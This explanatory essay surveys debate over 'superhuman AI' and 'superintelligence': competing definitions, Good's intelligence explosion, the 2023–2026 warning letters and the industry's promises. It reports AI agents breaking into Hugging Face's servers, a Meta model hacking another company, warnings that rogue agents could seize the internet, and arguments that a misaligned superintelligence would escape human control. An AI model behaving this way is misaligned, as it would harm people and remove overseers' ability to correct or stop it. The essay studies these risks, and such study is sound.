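# Talk of superhuman AI: what it does to democratic government, public understanding and the debate about AI risk

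## What people mean by superhuman AI and superintelligence

"Superhuman AI" is a loose name for computer systems that outperform people. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. For decades both terms appeared in technical papers and science fiction, and since 2023 they have become part of ordinary politics. Company heads use them in announcements, and scientists use them in warnings to legislators. In September 2026 President Trump used "super intelligence" as his new name for AI, telling the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins it "wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

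People disagree about whether talk of superhuman AI informs or misleads the public, and about how it affects governments that have to make decisions about AI. Some of that disagreement is about machines, but much of it arises because the word "superhuman" has at least three meanings.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

In the narrowest sense, an AI system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best people. This doesn't imply anything about its other abilities or whether it is conscious. Machines have been superhuman in this sense for a long time. Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, gives the example of Colossus, the British wartime computer that could help crack a code faster than any human. It read five thousand characters a second from a loop of paper tape, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever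 invent*, but it was of very little use outside codebreaking. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and chess programs such as Stockfish are superhuman in the same sense.

The second sense concerns work. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers a broad range of tasks, but only those people are paid for, so comforting a friend for free does not count. The charter does not specify whether the system must outperform the average worker or the best one.

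In the third sense, the machine is better than people at practically everything. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it is made of and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

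A scale proposed by Morris and colleagues shows how far apart the first and third senses are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it as a grid. Its rows rank systems by how well they perform against people, and its columns by how wide a range of tasks they cover. Systems in the top row, labelled "superhuman", outperform all humans. At the narrow end of that row are AlphaFold, Stockfish and the board-game program AlphaZero. At the general end is artificial superintelligence, which the grid marks as not yet achieved. Because the label applies at both ends, calling a system "superhuman" doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks it covers.

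AGI is the least consistently defined of these terms. It generally means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but writers set very different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, sets it above the smartest humans on all cognitive skills. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, splits the term into weak AGI, at roughly average human level, and full AGI, at or beyond expert level.

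OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* drops the charter's reference to paid work and defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". There may also be a third definition, since Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. Definitions based on a median office worker, a mind above every genius and a very large sum of money measure different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they have the same goal.

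The standard for superintelligence has mostly risen too. Bostrom required a machine to outperform the best individual brains, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of such experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also stress that even a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit any machine.

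### How a speaker slides from one sense to another

A member of parliament might say in a speech that superhuman AI already exists, because no grandmaster can beat the best chess programs. That is true if "superhuman" means superhuman at chess. She might then conclude that, since superhuman AI exists, parliament must settle this year whether people or machines will run the country. The conclusion seems to follow because she has used the same word throughout, but it now refers to a machine that could run a country. Such a machine would need strategic judgement, social skill and a wide knowledge of the world, which is more or less Bostrom's list, and the chess program is not evidence of any of them.

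Journalists make a shorter version of the same move. When OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition about economically valuable work accurately and then added: "It wants to make machines smarter than people." That takes one sentence to get from the second sense to something very near the third. (In fairness to the reporter, OpenAI later adopted almost the same wording.)

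One respectable argument for moving from the first sense to the third relies on the range of tasks at which AI is superhuman. Genewein and colleagues hold that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", and that the first AGI will therefore arrive with many superhuman abilities. If the list of tasks keeps growing, from games to proteins to batches of mathematical proofs, each addition is evidence about how far away a general system is. Unlike the speech about chess, this argument requires the person making it to show that the list is growing and to say what is still missing from it.

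Some definitions fall between these senses. According to Vallor, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that the phrase reduces being human to completing tasks. A vast array is more than chess and less than practically everything, but it is unclear how much less.

### From Good's machine to the pause letter

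The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The version that later writers quote most comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and used Colossus there.

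In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

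The argument's weak point is its assumption that the improvement will repeat. A machine that designs a better machine leads to an intelligence explosion only if the next improvement is at least as easy, or if the new machine's added ability outweighs the added difficulty. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI will speed up research enough to offset the tendency of each advance in a field to take more effort than the last. They think runaway growth is possible, but note that in finite systems such growth usually levels off long before it reaches any mathematical limit.

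Barrat complains that people who quote Good tend to leave out both the proviso about docility and the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought the machine might rescue humanity from its other troubles, and that it would more likely than not be built before 2000. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In an unpublished note of 1998, Good wrote that he suspected the machine would cause human extinction.

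In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He conceded that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides a computer program, he thought superhuman intelligence might come from networks that "wake up", people merging with their machines, or biologists improving the brain. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would ever add up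 to a human insight. Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good, who had hoped a superhuman machine would be docile. He saw little chance of that, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Bostrom's 1998 paper was calmer and mostly about hardware. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to readers well beyond specialists. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "dense meditation" that had unexpectedly become a bestseller, and summarized its argument as the claim that true AI might pose a greater danger than any previous technology, including nuclear weapons. Bostrom's best-known comparison is between humans facing superintelligence and gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than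 on themselves.

Superintelligence went from the subject of a bestseller to a matter of mass politics in 2023. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, coordinated an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Colossus had run nearly eighty years before. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since the letter. In September 2026 the triggers were a break-in by AI agents to the servers of the company Hugging Face, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

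### What speakers do with the word

Good's paper already mixed several kinds of statement, and later talk of superhuman AI mixes even more. Vinge's range of dates is a prediction, which events can prove wrong. Bengio is giving a warning when he tells lawmakers that people risk losing control to superhuman AIs, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop them. A warning can be sound even if the event is unlikely and never happens. People who make promises use them to ask for time, money or trust. Other statements are sales pitches, such as the one Vallor mentions for AI products advertised as "your child's superhuman tutor".

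One speaker can do several of these things within a page. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), writing as head of OpenAI, promises "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". In the next paragraph he warns of a future in which a handful of companies hold power by controlling superintelligence. OpenAI is a leading candidate to be one of those companies, and his remedy is to give as many people as possible the kind of product it sells. The warning may be entirely sincere, but it also helps sell the product, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone how much each motive influenced him.

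Only governments can make the word official. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump's move as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". An official name may lead people to believe false things, even though it is not itself true or false in the way a prediction is. There is some precedent for choosing a name with an audience in mind. John McCarthy and three colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal in 1955, and according to Sinha, McCarthy picked the phrase largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, then the dominant approach.

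### Frames, agendas and two kinds of danger

Researchers who study political communication use the term *framing* for what such choices of words might do. Robert Entman gave the standard account in a 1993 article, "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm". He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a view of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy.

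Speakers can frame AI in different ways without saying anything false, and each frame suggests a different problem and remedy. If they present its development as a race, the problem is falling behind, delay looks irresponsible, and the natural remedy is fewer rules. If they describe a runaway machine, the problem is loss of control, the cause is recklessness, and a halt seems the right response. If they treat the same system as a defective product, the obvious remedy is to go to court.

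Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people frame AI by analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewing 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three continuing disputes: whether engineers design AI from the top down or it emerges from scale, whether it is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. People who talk about superintelligence usually take a side on whether AI is a tool or something like a mind before they discuss how fast to develop it.

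A *framing effect* is a change in people's opinions caused by how an issue is presented. A frame can be common in newspapers without changing readers' opinions, so counting headlines cannot establish an effect. The most direct test is an experiment that shows different wordings to comparable groups of people.

*Agenda-setting* concerns which issues people think are important, rather than their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked a hundred undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were, and compared the answers with coverage in the news sources that served those voters. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. The study could not show which way the influence ran, since editors may also follow what their readers care about. The sample was also small, with a hundred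 voters from one university town. Later researchers still built a large literature on the study.

Existential risk and present harms compete for attention on the AI agenda. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if no one died. *Present harms* are the damage AI does now, such as bias in hiring, fraud, surveillance, false information and lost work. The main difference between the two is whether humanity gets a chance to recover. Timing separates them less clearly, because people who fear extinction often expect it within years, and present harms will presumably continue. The debate also includes other views, and Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues that distinguishes four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of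 risks, and the accelerationist view that development should go faster.

### Where the views divide

People disagree about this way of speaking on five main questions. The first is whether the description is accurate, and the answer can differ for each of the three senses. The second is whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms, or whether people who worry about one also worry more about the other. The third is whether hearing AI called superhuman changes what people think about it. The fourth is whether such talk changes laws, since legislators may repeat a phrase in a hearing and then pass the bill they would have passed anyway. The fifth is who gains the authority to say what survival requires if a government accepts that human survival is at stake. The candidates include the scientists who give the warnings, the companies that own the machines, the security services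 and the voters.

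## The case for warning about machines that surpass people

Many of the people who warn about superintelligence helped to create modern AI or work for the companies that build it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work outside the companies at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the bleakest view. The title of their 2025 book states it: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and several of their bosses also gave warnings.

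These people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it, but they give much the same reasons for speaking up. They think that "superintelligence" accurately describes a real prospect, and that the possible loss is so large that even a modest chance of it deserves attention. They also argue that people cannot agree to a risk that nobody has told them about.

### Letters and statements, 2023 to 2025

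*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter, which now has 31,810 names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted soon afterwards that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch, and that the real signatories did not all agree with every part of the letter.

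The letter covered much more than extinction. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda or take over fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

That May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't ask for a pause, a law or a treaty, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but not leaders from Meta.

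The demand became much stronger in October 2025, when a new group called for a ban, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A system that scientists trusted but the public rejected would therefore stay prohibited. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or how much public support would be enough.

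*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. Others include Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

Russell told the organizers that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers think it might cause extinction. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus, but it fits the one about public support less well, since people could refuse a machine that was perfectly safe. The signatories also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio spoke of what it would take "to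 safely advance toward" it, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary".

### Warnings from inside the companies

In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI might be close to recursive self-improvement, when AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. The company thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

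On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on thezvi. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that society might need to buy time, that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. It had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 by the programmer Simon Willison's later count. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big training gains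 were easier to find and now "kind of" wished they were harder.

In an essay in early September, Pachocki went further and argued that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards (summarized in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research that same weekend.

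Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people want), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

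That same week, Amodei called for a slower race and gave outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. By November, warnings were also coming from Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits (Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

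Many people suspect that these warnings are advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Axios reports that the companies are also accused of wanting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon anticipated the suspicion and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He later gave a better answer in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he no longer gained anything from a high valuation.

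That is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but it is no evidence about the executives who stayed. Axios' reporters add that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded more and more frightened over months of conversations, though readers can't check this account. In any case, the advertising charge concerns the speakers' motives, and a machine that could kill everyone would be just as dangerous if everyone who warned about it owned shares in the companies.

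Coxon also claimed to describe what "the people building AI" believe, but it's hard to know how many of them he speaks for. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, estimated that the July letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's when it came out. But the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and the letter did not mention extinction, so these percentages could be well above or below the share of employees who privately fear it.

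### Is "superintelligence" an accurate word?

The accuracy argument rests on the 2025 statement's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". People can find out whether a machine outperforms someone at a task by comparing the results, without knowing whether the machine experiences anything. A machine whose results were better than the best people's on essentially every cognitive task would be literally superintelligent, conscious or not.

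Amodei defines "powerful AI" the same way in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Such a system would use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks unsupervised, and do so with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". Coxon describes "superhuman systems" as ones that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Neither man mentions feelings or awareness. Vallor's objection that such definitions reduce people to the tasks they complete is a separate issue, because a comparison can be demeaning and still be true.

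The argument works only for people who keep to the definition, and those giving the warnings often don't. The 2023 letter refers to "digital minds", and Wang called Anthropic's model Claude "an alien mind that we don't understand". Better results at tasks do not show that a machine has a mind, so anyone who uses that word needs a further argument. The definition also shifts a little. Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement refers to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement uses "essentially all". A machine that beat everyone at two thirds of cognitive tasks but was hopeless at the rest would meet the press release's standard for superintelligence and fall well short of the statement's.

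Having an accurate word for a possible machine is also not evidence that anyone is about to build one. Wang was reacting to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Proving it is a single task, and Alpöge wrote that he had guided the model through it, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Wang drew a far broader conclusion, that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He thought the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". But know-how and experimentation are a large part of researchers' work, and a system that still needs people for them doesn't yet outperform people at essentially everything.

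Earlier predictions give some reason for caution about new ones. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

One reply to this objection, found in the July letter, is that preparation has to come before anyone is sure of the date. The letter's signatories wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time". Failed forecasts are weak evidence against that claim, but stronger evidence against people who name dates, as many of those giving warnings do. Coxon gave the end of the decade, and Amodei warned in September that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize the internet within six months (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development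 amid safety concerns*). Most of these claims are hard to prove wrong, because a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is not refuted if everyone is alive in 2037. Predictions about what machines will be able to do next year are a better test, and the sceptics' predictions of that kind have done badly in 2026.

### Why a modest probability could be enough

Under the magnitude argument, people should compare dangers by multiplying their severity by their probability. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and, unlike other disasters, would leave nobody to recover. If Hubinger's 10% is right, the expected loss is 800 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. At 2%, it is 160 million. A measure that reduced the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives, and very few harms that are certain to happen are that large.

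The argument also requires that people can lower the probability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they can, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI is "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, any single figure for the chance of extinction is partly a guess about how people will behave.

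Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They argue in their book that developers can't choose precisely what an AI system will end up pursuing, because they train it rather than write it line by line. In their view, a superintelligence whose aims differed from ours would have its own uses for the resources people live on, and people would not be able to stop it.

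Numbers like these are hard to use because there are no past cases of superintelligence to base them on. Hubinger offered his figure as what "I personally think", and Axios' own editors describe the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". But the probability matters, because the size of a catastrophe can't alone settle how much attention it deserves. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be eight thousand lives, and fraud or lost work might well deserve more attention.

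Soares replies, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately". This is a strong answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, since ignoring the danger makes sense only if one is confident that the chance is tiny. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do instead, because engineers know how bridges fail because many have, and closing a bridge only forces people to take a detour.

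Stopping AI could mean giving up much more. Amodei entered the field because he expected AI to speed up the search for medical treatments, and a halt would delay those treatments. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. Someone who accepts both points has to weigh one risk of catastrophe against another, which the simple multiplication leaves out. Pachocki doesn't think the need for defences justifies "racing forward at all costs".

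People can warn about superhuman AI without ignoring smaller harms. When Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, launched the 2023 statement, he said the world needed to deal with both immediate risks, such as misinformation, and the possibility of extinction.

### Consent

If a company built a machine that nobody could control, people who had never used its products would suffer along with everyone else, and no later election could undo the harm. People who base their warnings on consent conclude that the public should have a say before that happens. The public can have a say only if it knows what may be coming, so those who know have a duty to tell it. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Coxon called the race a "hubristic gamble" that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning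 its internal messaging system (CTech's *Gambling with our lives*).

The argument assumes that the companies have kept something from the public, as Coxon believes they have. He says executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The possibility of "extinction" was never secret, since three company heads publicly acknowledged it in 2023. But if Coxon and Marks are right, the public didn't know how seriously those people meant it.

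A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's post was one more "doomsday" message that leaves people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That is a serious problem for the consent argument. A patient who is told only that an operation might kill him doesn't know enough to decide. He also needs some idea of the odds, the reasons behind them and the alternatives. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the July signatories, seems to have had something like this in mind when he asked for more openness about how companies train their most advanced models, how they use them internally and what safeguards they have. Another post about the end of the world probably would not help with that, but companies could help by giving outside evaluators access.

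An informed public might also approve of developing superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute released an opinion poll with its 2025 statement. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that none of the developers had been "asking humanity if this is OK. We did", although the poll covered only the United States.

### Disagreements about tone and remedy

In January 2026 Amodei criticized "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often used exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" to look like a sensible moderate. Eight months later Amodei warned about rogue agents taking over the internet.

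Soares found the July letter too soft. He disliked its opening, about a "dramatically better future", and thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents when signatories meant the end of humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but thought, probably correctly, that many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop". One OpenAI employee who signed looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and opposes stopping. Another, Leo Gao, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Both could sign because the letter was vague about what they feared, so the letter is weak evidence that they agree.

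The proposed remedies range from changes in company policy to a worldwide halt. Wang calls the idea that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy thinking". Amodei had used the word "inevitable" in January for the passage humanity was entering. But when critics pressed Wang, he pointed to things Meta was already doing, such as delaying its Muse model and calling on all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Coxon hopes US companies will agree to slow down, and thinks preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the work everywhere.

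Apart from company policies like Meta's, nearly all of these remedies depend on rivals slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty. Every company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Coxon thinks this is why people at Anthropic keep building something that frightens them. He wrote that they understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

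## The case for superintelligence as a goal and a race to win

Two years after signing the statement about extinction, Altman described superintelligence as good news. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He also wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes that line and adds that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, was glad that Altman had published his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when the default outcome was the opposite.

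People who share Altman's hopes for superintelligence often also argue that some country or company will build it first, and that theirs should be the one. These views are separate, since someone could want the cures without believing there is a race, or fear superintelligence and still want their own country to build it first.

### What the companies promise

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced in July 2025 that he wanted to build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he expected a change as large as the agricultural revolution, but thought individuals would feel the most important effects in their own lives. PPC Land contrasts this focus on individuals with rivals' plans to automate work centrally.

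Zuckerberg gave the details in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He predicts that everyone will have an agent that works day and night on their health, finances and career, and a tutor with "a PhD in every subject". He expects people to start businesses without raising money or hiring large teams. He and his wife once hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects that much sooner. He also predicts more jobs over time. He reasons that computing power will always be limited, so using it to automate existing work would be wasteful if people could use AI to invent very valuable things.

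Zuckerberg's argument about jobs depends on invention paying better than replacing staff, but he doesn't show that it will. He cites "recent statistics" without naming them, and he concedes that the change will be much harder for workers if companies focused on automating office work take the lead. Some of his examples also have little to do with superintelligence. His own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients, which is useful but something an ordinary assistant could easily do.

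The promise of scientific discovery has better support. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of result that optimists had predicted, and Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that might be useful for editing genes. Cures are further off, because new drugs still have to go through trials. Zuckerberg seems to recognize that intelligence isn't the only constraint, since he asks regulators to speed up the testing and approval of treatments.

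Companies make similar promises when they sell shares. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion from the public in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX looks forward to "an age of abundance" and estimates the possible market for AI at $26.5 trillion, most of it in software for businesses. Its AI division took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of about twice that. A market of trillions makes sense only if AI does a large share of the world's paid work, which is close to OpenAI's old definition of AGI.

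Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that SpaceX's pitch depends on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is near. The company's glossary defines neither term, though it defines "Kardashev Type II", a civilization that uses all the energy of its star. Maréchal also quotes Musk's forecast at Davos in 2026 that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" within five years.

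Anthropic's prospectus is an odd mixture of promises and warnings. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's hopes of curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, and its fears about biological weapons and surveillance states. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately fear. The promises could still come true even if, as critics say, they mainly serve to attract investors.

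### Would spreading it widely make it safe?

Zuckerberg wants to counter the dangers of superintelligence by giving it to everyone. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and to AI itself. In his view, many agents with different owners would keep each other in check, so the main danger is a single superintelligence that nobody can match. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that he published the essay days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

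The comparison works in court because each side can answer the other's arguments, but it works less well where attacking is easier than defending. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that flaws in the software that runs power grids and other vital systems can go unrepaired for years, and an attacker needs to find only one. They therefore want to keep the most dangerous AI systems out of the hands of terrorists. Alexandr Wang, the third author, now runs AI at Meta. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, which is plausible for hacking. On biological weapons, he says that there are few precedents and that he would change course if harmful examples began to emerge, but with a contagious disease that could be too late.

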